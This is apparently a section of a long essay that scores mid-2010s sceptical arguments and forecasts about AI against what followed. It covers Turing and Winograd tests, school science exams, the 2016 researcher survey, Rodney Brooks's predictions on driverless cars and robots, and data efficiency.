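Jones and Bergen are the most convincing here. Their three experiments leave little doubt that ordinary people can't reliably identify a well-prompted model in a short text conversation. But a result based mostly on small talk is weak evidence of human-level intelligence, so Chen and colleagues need their other evidence to support that claim. Temtsin and colleagues are right that no machine has passed stricter forms of the test, but a single trial of a 2023 model is weak evidence that current models would fail them.

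### Why so many failures said so little

In 2015, no program could pass for human with a judge who was really trying, and Marcus's low opinion of phone assistants was fair. The inference that progress would be slow proved wrong within ten years, because the models that passed came from the faster machines, extra data and better learning algorithms that Marcus had bet against.

One weakness of the record was that it mostly covered a single method. Nearly all chatbots before language models relied on replies or rules written by hand, and many of their makers were hobbyists competing for a few thousand dollars. Fifty years of failure by these chatbots was good evidence that hand-written replies would never be enough. But hardly anyone had entered a program that learned from huge amounts of text, so the record didn't show what such programs could do.

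The test is also a bad measure of how far a program still has to go. In 2025 interrogators picked GPT-4o as the human in 21% of games and ELIZA in 23%. Those scores don't reflect AI's progress since the 1960s, when ELIZA was written. GPT-4o could translate, write programs and explain a legal contract, and ELIZA could do none of these. In an earlier test with one partner at a time, judges had taken GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time when it had a persona. GPT-4.5 failed without a persona but passed when a paragraph of instructions gave it one.

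A pass is almost as hard to interpret. Sceptics who argued from failed tests assumed that a machine would need nearly every human ability to get through a conversation, because an interrogator might ask about anything. People who expected a pass to mean that human-level AI had arrived made the same assumption. In practice, interrogators asked about everyday topics such as people's weekends, which LLaMa 3.1 could handle in 2025. When Epoch AI tried much stronger models on its own work in late 2026, even those did not meet its standard for an employee.

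## The claim that machines lacked common sense and could not pass school exams

Long before language models passed for human, some AI researchers complained that small talk is easy for a program to fake. They wanted tests with fixed questions and right answers, so that a program could not change the subject. In 2016 machines did badly on two such tests. Sceptics concluded that machines lacked common sense and that nobody knew how to give it to them, a more specific conclusion than they had drawn from the Turing test.

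### Questions a program cannot dodge

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that the Turing test requires a machine to deceive people, because it must invent a height or a childhood to answer ordinary questions. They also argued that people are very forgiving about what counts as conversation. In transcripts of the Loebner Prize, they found puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, but few clear and direct answers. They wanted a test that any English-speaking adult could pass easily and that needed no expert judges.

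Their solution was a kind of sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd had used in 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. This is the best-known example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

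"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Most readers see this without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous. They seem to rely on the physical fact that one thing won't fit inside another if the first is too big or the second too small.

A program that has no such knowledge and always picks the first noun gets "big" right and "small" wrong. A program that always picks the nearest noun does the opposite. Any rule that ignores the changed word gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. The examiners choose at random which of the two to use, so such a rule scores about 50%.

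Counting which words occur together wasn't supposed to help either, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. Levesque and colleagues excluded questions that such counts could answer. They rejected one about some women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" as too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. They rejected another about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "fast" often appears near "racecar". They called the remaining questions "Google-proof" and expected that access to a large collection of English text "would likely not help much".

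### The contest of July 2016

Nuance Communications, a speech-software company, offered $25,000 for a program that did about as well as people. Good schemas were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The organisers therefore planned a first round of ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from books, and kept the schemas for programs that scored at least 90%. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz) includes a pronoun problem adapted from *Little Women*, in which Mrs March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as if it were her own. A reader can work out from "as if" that "she" is not the mother.

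*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports the results of six programs that four entrants brought to an AI conference in New York. The programs got between 19 and 29 of the 60 questions right, or 32% to 48%. Unexpected punctuation in the question file had affected the three programs from Quan Liu's team at the University of Science and Technology of China. On a corrected file, two of the three got 35 right, the 58% that people usually quote.

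Guessing would have scored about 44%, or about 26 of the 60 questions, because some questions had more than two possible answers. A guesser would get 35 or more right only about one time in fifty, so Liu's best programs were probably better than guessing, but not much better. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tested a larger pool of such questions on 21 people, and 91% of the answers matched the intended ones. No program reached the second round. The organisers offered the contest again for 2018, but it never ran.

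Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that this was "a foundational problem in AI" and that he didn't expect anyone to pass in 2018 either. He said a winning program would have shown "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge", though it would not have solved all of AI. Marcus, who advised the contest, found it "unsurprising that machines were barely better than chance". He noted that Google and Facebook had not entered, and said it would have astounded him if they had come and scored 100%. MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots’ Stupidity* (2016), which quotes him, explained that the problem was so hard because writing common-sense knowledge out by hand would take impossibly long, and computers could not easily learn about the world from statistics about text.

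### The eighth-grade science contest

Marcus's 2015 list of things no machine could do included passing an eighth-grade science exam, which American pupils take at about 13. Etzioni's Allen Institute for AI had been working on school science since 2014, and in October 2015 it opened a public contest on the problem with a first prize of $50,000. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program. To stop people from answering by hand, the institute hid the 2,583 real questions of the final test among more than 18,000 fake ones.

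Some questions needed only a fact, such as the number of chromosomes in a human cell. Others required common sense, as the trophy and suitcase question did. One was how city administrators can encourage people to save energy, and the options were cheaper parking, bigger car parks, cheaper petrol, and cheaper bus and subway fares. To answer it, a pupil has to work out how prices affect the way people travel.

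Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. A simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. Chaim Linhart came first with 59.31%, and the next two teams were within about one percentage point. Linhart estimated that searching texts alone would have got him to 55%. Much of the rest came from clues in how the questions were written, such as the length of the answers. All three winners said that scoring 80% or more would take deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

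Etzioni used this result and his survey of AAAI Fellows to argue that fears about superintelligence were premature. "This is just the multiple choice test," he told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*. He argued that human-level intelligence requires reasoning across a broad range of tasks, which AlphaGo's victory had not shown. The science exam covered a somewhat broader range, and programs kept failing it. He considered malevolent AI a reasonable concern on a scale of 50 or 100 years. But the contest did not show how long programs would keep failing, and one passed the multiple-choice questions three years later.

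### Ninety per cent on the pronouns

In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a simple method on the standard collection of 273 schema sentences. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a language model to calculate which version was more probable. In the trophy example, the model would compare "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big". They gave it no facts about containers, but it scored 63.7%, already better than the best system of hand-written rules. Kocijan and colleagues list the later results.

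| Date | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on a large set of similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |
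| | People, in two studies | 92.1% and 96.5% |

The best system of 2019 scored 90% on pronoun problems like those in the 2016 contest, a score that would have qualified it for the second round.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who reached 90.1%, distrusted their own result. In *WinoGrande*, they suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the sentences, so they built a larger and harder set. They paid people online to write tens of thousands of new questions and had other people check them. They then removed questions that looked too easy for a machine. To find these, they trained 64 very simple programs to predict each answer from the numbers that RoBERTa uses internally to represent the question. They could remove a question if at least three-quarters of the predictions for it were right. About 12,000 of 44,000 questions remained.

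Even after training on 41,000 practice questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, while people scored 94%. With only 800 practice questions, it scored about 59%. In MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, Yejin Choi, who led the work, said that high scores on the older test were "not a general-task achievement". She said, "We somehow need to find a different game plan," and thought that machines would need techniques besides deep learning, such as structured models of knowledge.

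The old plan of using larger language models and more practice questions at least raised the scores, which reached 84.6% and then 89.4% in 2020, and 91.3% in 2021. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

### Aristo passes part of the science exam

The Allen Institute's own system, Aristo, passed the science test in 2019. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aristo correctly answered 91.6% of a set of multiple-choice questions from New York State's eighth-grade exam. It also scored over 83% on questions for pupils about to leave high school. Etzioni, a co-author of the paper, had earlier cited machines' inability to pass such a test as evidence of how far AI had to go.

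Aristo combined eight programs. Some searched for sentences that stated the answer, and some reasoned over collections of facts, but the two that used the language models BERT and RoBERTa contributed most to its score. The institute had spent years on the other methods, but its scores rose most when it adopted language models that others had trained on general text.

Aristo passed only part of the exam. The institute left out questions that had diagrams or needed written answers, and the remaining questions make up only about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. The 2016 contest used different questions, from private companies, so its 59% and Aristo's 91.6% aren't strictly comparable. Marcus had asked for an "open-ended AI system that can figure out how" to pass, but the institute had built and trained Aristo for science questions.

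General models soon met that stricter condition. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which it had not built for science exams, scored 96% on the harder part of a public set of school science questions that Aristo's developers had also used. Current models can also read diagrams and write out their answers.

### The essay and the military campaign

One of the two remaining items on Marcus's 2015 list was an essay good enough to pass a freshman composition class, the basic writing course at American universities. Machines can now write one. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted answers by GPT-4, including essays, to their own university's psychology exams. Markers failed to detect 94% of the AI answers and on average graded them higher than real students' work. The exams tested psychology rather than composition, but they were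 marked to the standard of a degree course.

The other item was a machine that could read everything on the Web about war and then "plot a decent campaign". This is harder to score. Language models have been trained on much of the Web's writing about war, and they can write a campaign plan on request. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave GPT-4 a written mission and material from military doctrine. It drafted plans for a small simulated battle within seconds, and the plans performed well in the simulation. But a real campaign lasts for months against an enemy who adapts, and nobody can rerun a war to compare two plans.

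Planning is easier to check in software, where models now often complete long engineering tasks that require a good deal of it. It seems fair to say that machines can draft a campaign, but that no one has shown they can plan a decent one from start to finish.

### Did high scores show common sense?

Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, who had all worked on the Winograd challenge, co-wrote the 2022 paper on its defeat with Kocijan. They accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that the machines had common sense. They cited three explanations for the high scores from a study by Yanai Elazar and others: lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and answers that had leaked into the training text. Scores dropped significantly when Elazar's team corrected for these.

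Some schemas did contain leftover clues. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so word associations are enough to work out what "it" refers to. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These can't explain a score of 90%, because a model that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. A model that scored 90.1% must have got at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

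The drop to 79.1% on WinoGrande is stronger evidence, since a person who understands the old questions doesn't find the new ones much harder. But its meaning is not entirely clear, because the researchers removed questions whose answers were easy to extract from RoBERTa's internal numbers. That would remove questions RoBERTa solved by a trick, but it could also remove questions RoBERTa had understood. Davis told MIT Technology Review that many of the examples in the paper were "seriously flawed". Kocijan and colleagues quote a question from the published set that gives away its own answer. It says a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, then asks which of the two was "square".

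Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested word association directly. RoBERTa scored 50%, no better than guessing, when it was shown only the words around the blank, and 79.1% when it was shown the whole sentence. It was therefore using more than nearby words, though it may still have relied on subtler patterns.

Leaks are harder to rule out, because the schemas have been on the Web since about 2011. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training text and found nearly half of the 273 sentences in it, although not in the form of the test. GPT-3 scored only slightly lower on the sentences OpenAI had not found there. Clark and colleagues tried Aristo on the eighth-grade exams of 2017 to 2019, which weren't in their data, and it scored 93.3%. When they showed a retrained version only the answer options, it scored 38% across all their question sets, so Aristo could not have been relying mostly on the form of the answers.

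They also changed the options in the question about saving energy so that petrol became more expensive and bus fares went up, and Aristo correctly switched its answer to petrol. But if Daniel picked up a football, dropped it and then got some milk, Aristo usually couldn't work out how many objects he was holding. It got 6% of such questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

The objection was largely correct for the systems of 2019. They had learned more than tricks, but much less than a child's common sense, and some needed tens of thousands of practice questions. The objection is much weaker against later models. Before the 2016 contest, Morgenstern and colleagues had listed abilities that a winning system's common sense should make possible, including better translation of pronouns, understanding and writing stories, and planning. RoBERTa could do almost none of this. Kocijan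 and colleagues, who no longer trusted short multiple-choice questions, suggested that a better test might be to read a long document and give free-form answers to questions about it, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Millions of people now use language models for both.

A model that regularly confused the trophy with the suitcase would be useless for such work. Models still make mistakes that no child would make, and as of 2026 they have yet to beat some tests of everyday reasoning. These failures are a good reason to doubt that models' common sense is as reliable as a person's, but they don't show that models lack it entirely.

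### Nobody had to write the knowledge down

These tests were mostly well designed. The questions were easy for people and hard for the programs of the time, and a program could not pass by making jokes. Programs did fail the tests in 2016, and Etzioni and Marcus were right that no machine could do these things then.

They were wrong about what it would take to pass. Most of the entrants in the 2016 pronoun contest had programmed knowledge in by hand, and Kocijan and colleagues note that they had included only what the published examples needed. One later system shows why this approach made little progress. Its logic worked, but it relied on a person to do most of the understanding first. It solved 84% of the schemas when its designer supplied the background facts and the analysis of each sentence by hand, but fewer than half when software had to analyse the sentences.

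Language models got common-sense knowledge from text, which the designers had expected to be of little use. The clearest evidence is the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, which are much the same kind of network. RoBERTa's developers trained it for longer on more text, and it scored 79.1% on WinoGrande against BERT's 64.9%. No one had added a theory of common sense or a list of facts about everyday objects to either model, so this part of the sceptics' argument failed.

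Kocijan and colleagues likewise wrote that it had been a mistake to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, had warned the organisers about this in 2011, when he told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5% in May 2019.

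## Forecasts from the same years about robots, driving and specific tasks

The arguments about chips, the brain and failed tests all implied slower progress than what followed. But some sceptics of the 2010s were right, and a review of only the failed arguments would miss them. In the same years, other people forecast narrower things, such as when a robot would fold laundry or when driverless taxis would reach fifty cities. Many of the dates they gave, optimists and pessimists alike, have now passed.

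### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

The largest set of forecasts comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted in May and June 2016, 352 answered.

Their broadest question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher bar than human-level AI. The combined answer was a 50% chance within 45 years. When they asked some of the researchers when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 122 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 77-year gap between answers to nearly the same question is a good reason not to rely on either.

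The narrower questions are more useful. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 specific tasks and a few jobs. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to try. Some researchers named the year by which a task would have an even chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the 10-year period ended in mid-2026.

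The table below covers twelve of these tasks and jobs. To avoid cherry-picking, it includes all six for which Grace and colleagues gave a year in their abstract, both mathematical tasks, the only coding task, and all three that need a robot. Half involve text, code or mathematics, and half are physical, if shop assistant work counts as physical. A task counts as done if, by December 2026, someone had shown a machine doing all of it to the standard in the question. "Partly" means that a machine had done an important part. The median years come from the paper, and the chances for 2026 come from the fuller results that AI Impacts published.

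| Task or job | Median forecast | Chance given for 2026 | By December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 50% | Done, about on time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 50% | Done in about 2021 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades at high school | 2026 | 25% | Done in 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | 1% | Not shown |
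| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% | Done in 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 5% | Partly, in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | 55% | Not shown |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | 57.5% | Not shown |
| Truck driver | 2027 | 50% | Partly |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 30% | Done in 2026 |
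| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 30% | Not shown |
| Surgeon | 2053 | 5% | Not shown |

OpenAI's Codex wrote short Python programs in 2021, but its training data contained many sorting programs. The survey question was not written with that in mind, so a strict judge might date the achievement later. GPT-4 got the top grade in an American school-leaving history exam, including the essays, in 2023. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90. Models answered hundreds of open mathematical questions in October 2026, but people still chose most of the questions, and choosing them was part of the task described in the survey.

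In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Honor finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, which no person has done on a road. In 2025, the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but truck drivers also have to deal with city streets, bad weather and loading docks.

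AI reached the mathematics milestone decades earlier than researchers had forecast, and the code and essay milestones about three years earlier. The only overdue tasks are folding laundry and assembling Lego, which both require handling objects. In 2016 the typical researcher thought a machine was eleven times as likely to fold laundry well by 2026 as to match the best students in the Putnam competition.

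The probabilities also barely distinguished the tasks that machines would master from the rest. Leaving out the two "partly" cases, they averaged 32% for the five tasks that machines mastered and 30% for the five they did not. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The researchers score 0.32 on these ten tasks, while someone who had said 30% every time would score 0.29. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the answers depended on how Grace and colleagues put the question. Researchers asked to name a year gave the history essay an even chance by 2023, which was exactly right, while those asked for a probability gave it only 25% by 2026.

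### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, who had put human-level AI well over 100 years away, published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks 2018), a list of nearer-term predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He started from the observation that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first successful demonstration. He knew this from founding companies that sold robots to homes and factories.

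For most predictions, he gave either the earliest year something would happen ("no earlier than 2030") or the latest ("by 2040"). He promised to score himself every January until 2050, and in July 2026 he also gave early scores to the predictions due by 2028. The table lists the predictions most relevant here.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxis without drivers in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
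| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas in October |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None by July |
| Robots that carry parcels from the van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2028 | No convincing demonstration by July |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one by July |
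| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Slow progress |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |

Brooks judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. That is mostly fair, but "no earlier than" dates are easy to get right. A sceptic who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every prediction would seldom be wrong. His "by" dates are a better test of whether he could judge speed in both directions, because delays can make them wrong. For example, he expected two American companies to have put people into orbit by 2022, but the second did not do so until 2024.

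### Driverless cars, promised and delivered

The optimists also gave dates, and *AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) repeats several from a magazine article. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2015 that the company's cars would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people could safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, once hoped that his son would not need a driving licence by 2020. By 2019 he was talking about 30 to 50 years.

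Musk said in 2019 that a million Teslas would have self-driving hardware the next year, reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. Some people took this to mean a million robotaxis. Brooks predicted that the public would not be able to hire any of these on 31 December 2020, and he was right. He also keeps a list of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. He says eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

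Driverless taxis did arrive, but later than forecast and in a more limited form. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, served five US cities at the end of 2025. By 2 September 2026 it served 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and it opened in Las Vegas two weeks later. In October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It has expanded more slowly abroad. It had planned to start commercial service in London in September but still had no permit when it opened in Las Vegas (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*).

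Waymo's fleet had reached an estimated 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by then (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove there.

People still help driverless cars. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes three groups of helpers: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who do things like close a door that a passenger left open. This reliance on people caused problems on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop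 sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that stationary cars blocked junctions.

Because of these helpers, Brooks does not count his 2032 prediction as a miss. He marks it "hemming and hawing", his category for developments that resemble what he said would take longer but are not quite what people had promised. He has a point, since companies had promised cars that needed no human help. But a passenger can now order a car and ride to a destination without a driver in it, and by that ordinary standard Brooks was wrong by about eight years.

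Brooks was less strict about his prediction for fifty cities. In July he counted services with remote helpers, but still declared the prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold in 2027. It tripled instead, so reaching fifty by the end of 2027 would take a little more than another tripling. Herger reports that Waymo is preparing to enter about a dozen more US cities, so Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected. The count also depends on where one draws city boundaries, because a metropolitan area such as Phoenix contains several of the hundred biggest cities.

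Under the looser definition, Brooks's two predictions come out as one clear miss and one likely success. His record is still much better than the executives', and he was right that self-driving cars would take many years to become common after they first worked.

### Why hands are late

Brooks's predictions about robots have held up best. In the past eight years engineers have greatly improved suction grippers, which can now pick objects out of a jumbled pile. But Brooks says that progress on hands with fingers has been very slow, and that machine learning has failed to speed it up.

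Brooks explains that a suction gripper's soft plastic cup bends to fit whatever it touches, and the vacuum holds the object. The software mostly has to choose where to put the cup, which it can learn from pictures. A hand with fingers has to adjust its force continuously as an object slips, tips or gives way. People do this by touch, often without looking, and can hold several small things in one hand while moving one of them. Brooks argues that companies that train robots on visual data leave out the forces and weights that matter most.

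Brooks may be biased, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he has long criticised the makers of humanoid ones. But in December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several makers of humanoid robots also thought the field was overhyped. One founder, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids with the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Robots can fold clothes, but Brooks found their grasping "painfully slow" in the companies' own videos. The housecleaning robot that researchers had told the White House to watch for has still not appeared.

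The Beijing half-marathon shows that the difficulty is not with robot bodies in general. A running robot meets the same hard, flat road at every step, and developers can have it practise on such a road millions of times in simulation. Brooks similarly points out that the robots that dance and somersault in videos have practised for exactly the floor they perform on.

### The surprise of language models

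Brooks predicted in 2018 that a "next big thing" "beyond deep learning" would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers about it. He counts this as correct. Large language models (LLMs) became famous in 2023, and Google's paper on the transformer had come out in June 2017. He admits that he "had no idea it would be LLMs". The score is generous because LLMs are a form of deep learning.

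The rest of Brooks's 2018 list of AI predictions contains almost nothing about the abilities that improved most. It includes a conversational agent but no machine that writes software, passes exams or proves theorems. Even in January 2026, he described coding assistants as real progress in a "high impact, but narrow" field. Ten months later, Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis.

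Brooks (2026) argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that forecasts so often fail because people confuse the different speeds of research, hype, deployment and changes to the whole economy. He thinks a new research idea usually needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. The second figure fits his example, Linux, but not chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said less than three years later that 800 million people used it every week. Brooks could answer that typing questions into a chatbot is different from rebuilding a business around it. Still, his sense of how fast technology spreads came largely from machines that someone has to build, deliver and repair.

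### Machines need far more data than people

Marcus argued in 2015 that people learn from far less data than machines do, and this is still true. Grace and colleagues noted in their survey that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games of Go against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. The researchers they surveyed did not expect a program to beat the best players after playing only as many games as a human does until about 2034. David Wu's program KataGo reached superhuman strength in 2019 with about 4.2 million games, far fewer than AlphaGo but still more than 80 times as many as Lee.

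The gap is much wider for language. Alex Warstadt and others estimated that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. They drew on estimates that Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017 from day-long recordings of American families, and used them to plan BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on about as many words as a child hears. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is between 130,000 and 470,000 times as many as a child hears by twelve. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 85,000 years to read them all.

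The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. But blind children also learn to talk, so sight can't explain most of the difference. Some of the difference comes from expecting models to know far more than a child does. In the first BabyLM contest, the best models trained on at most 100 million words scored higher on tests, mostly of grammar, than some models trained on trillions.

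So the premise was true, but needing 100,000 times as much text did not hold language models back. People had already put trillions of words on the Web for other reasons, and companies could copy them for very little money. A company also has to train a model only once before millions of people can use it, whereas every child has to learn to talk from the beginning.

Training data is scarcer for some tasks than for others, which may explain much of the pattern in the 2016 forecasts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a model's attempts, so the model can produce its own practice material. A robot can practise running in simulation. But nobody has a Web-sized record of what fingers feel when they fold a shirt, and contact with soft cloth is hard to simulate accurately. Brooks doubts that more data would be enough, because he thinks robots that handle people safely also need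 new materials and mechanical designs.

### What the better forecasts had in common

In each of his successful forecasts, Brooks named a task, gave a date, and reasoned from the limits of machines already in use. Naming a task and a date makes a forecast possible to check, but doesn't make it accurate. The researchers of 2016 named the Putnam competition and were wrong by 25 years. Musk named a route and a year, and he was wrong too.

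Experience with real machines seems to help forecasters more, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Urmson knew driverless cars as well as anyone, and he still hoped they would be common by 2020. Brooks had spent decades building robots, and progress on several of his robot predictions has been slower than even he expected. For large language models, forecasters in 2018 had almost no experience to draw on, because hardly anyone used them yet.

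Brooks usually respected this limit. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no experience in the subject. He was less careful the following year in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, where he argued that a machine with human-level intelligence must at least be able to drive. Since Urmson had said that driverless cars were 30 to 50 years away, Brooks concluded that human-level AI was at least as distant.

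The logic holds if human-level AI includes driving, but Brooks used the wrong number. A reader replied with interviews in which Urmson expected small driverless services within five years and a gradual spread over the next 30 to 50. Waymo opened such a service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Brooks answered that the longer figure was for cars that can drive anywhere, but in the interviews Urmson was describing how long the cars would take to spread. Brooks had confused the time needed to deploy a technology with the time needed to invent it, the mistake he warned against in 2026. His argument also set an earliest date only for a machine with every human ability, and gave no reason to expect machines to drive through a power cut before they could prove a theorem.

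## Where the arguments went wrong, and who saw it at the time

Most sceptics of the mid-2010s had their facts right. The table lists the arguments scored in the earlier sections, including one about robot hands that has held up. Each argument's premise was at least mostly true at the time.

| Argument | Premise | Was it true? | Link | Did it hold? | Workaround |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
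| Chips | Transistors would soon stop shrinking | Mostly | Computing for AI grows fast only while they shrink | No | Specialised chips, more of them, and more money |
| Brain science | Nobody understood how the brain produces intelligence | Yes, and it still is | Engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it | No, for language, mathematics and programming | Training on text and feedback |
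| Conversation | No program could pass for human | Yes | Passing would take nearly every human ability | No | Language models with a persona |
| Common sense and exams | Programs failed pronoun tests and science exams | Yes | Bigger models and more text would not be enough | No | Bigger models and more text |
| Separate tools | Each use of AI needed its own methods | Yes | Narrow methods would not lead to a broad one | No | One network trained on text about everything |
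| Hunger for data | Machines need far more examples than people | Yes, and it still is | This would hold them back | No, for text | Copying the Web |
| Robot hands | Hands with fingers were clumsy | Yes | Machine learning would not soon fix them | Yes, so far | Suction grippers, for simple picking |

Language models broke five of the six links, so the record is closer to two independent failures than to six. This makes it a weaker case against bottleneck arguments in general than it first appears.

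### One input or one route is seldom the only one

The mistake about chips was to treat one source of growth in computing as the only one. The computing available for AI is roughly the product of several factors, such as the number of chips, the speed of each and the time they run. If four such factors each grow by 20% a year, their product about doubles every year (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If one of them stops growing, the product still grows by 73% a year. Anyone who argues from one factor therefore has to show that the others will stop too, or can't make up for it. Schmidhuber made roughly this reply in 2017, when he pointed to a trend in the price of computing that was older than the microchip.

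Some inputs have no substitute. A baker without flour can't make bread, however much yeast she buys. There was already evidence in 2016 that transistors weren't like flour, since chip designers had spent a decade working around stalled clock speeds.

People who said that AI had to wait for neuroscience treated one route as the only one. Allen and Greaves avoided this by listing three, but several unlikely routes can add up to a fairly likely result. If, for illustration, each of three routes has an independent 20% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Allen and Greaves could reply that the chances were not independent, because they expected the same complexity to slow all three. That would lower the total only if the complexity slowed engineering too.

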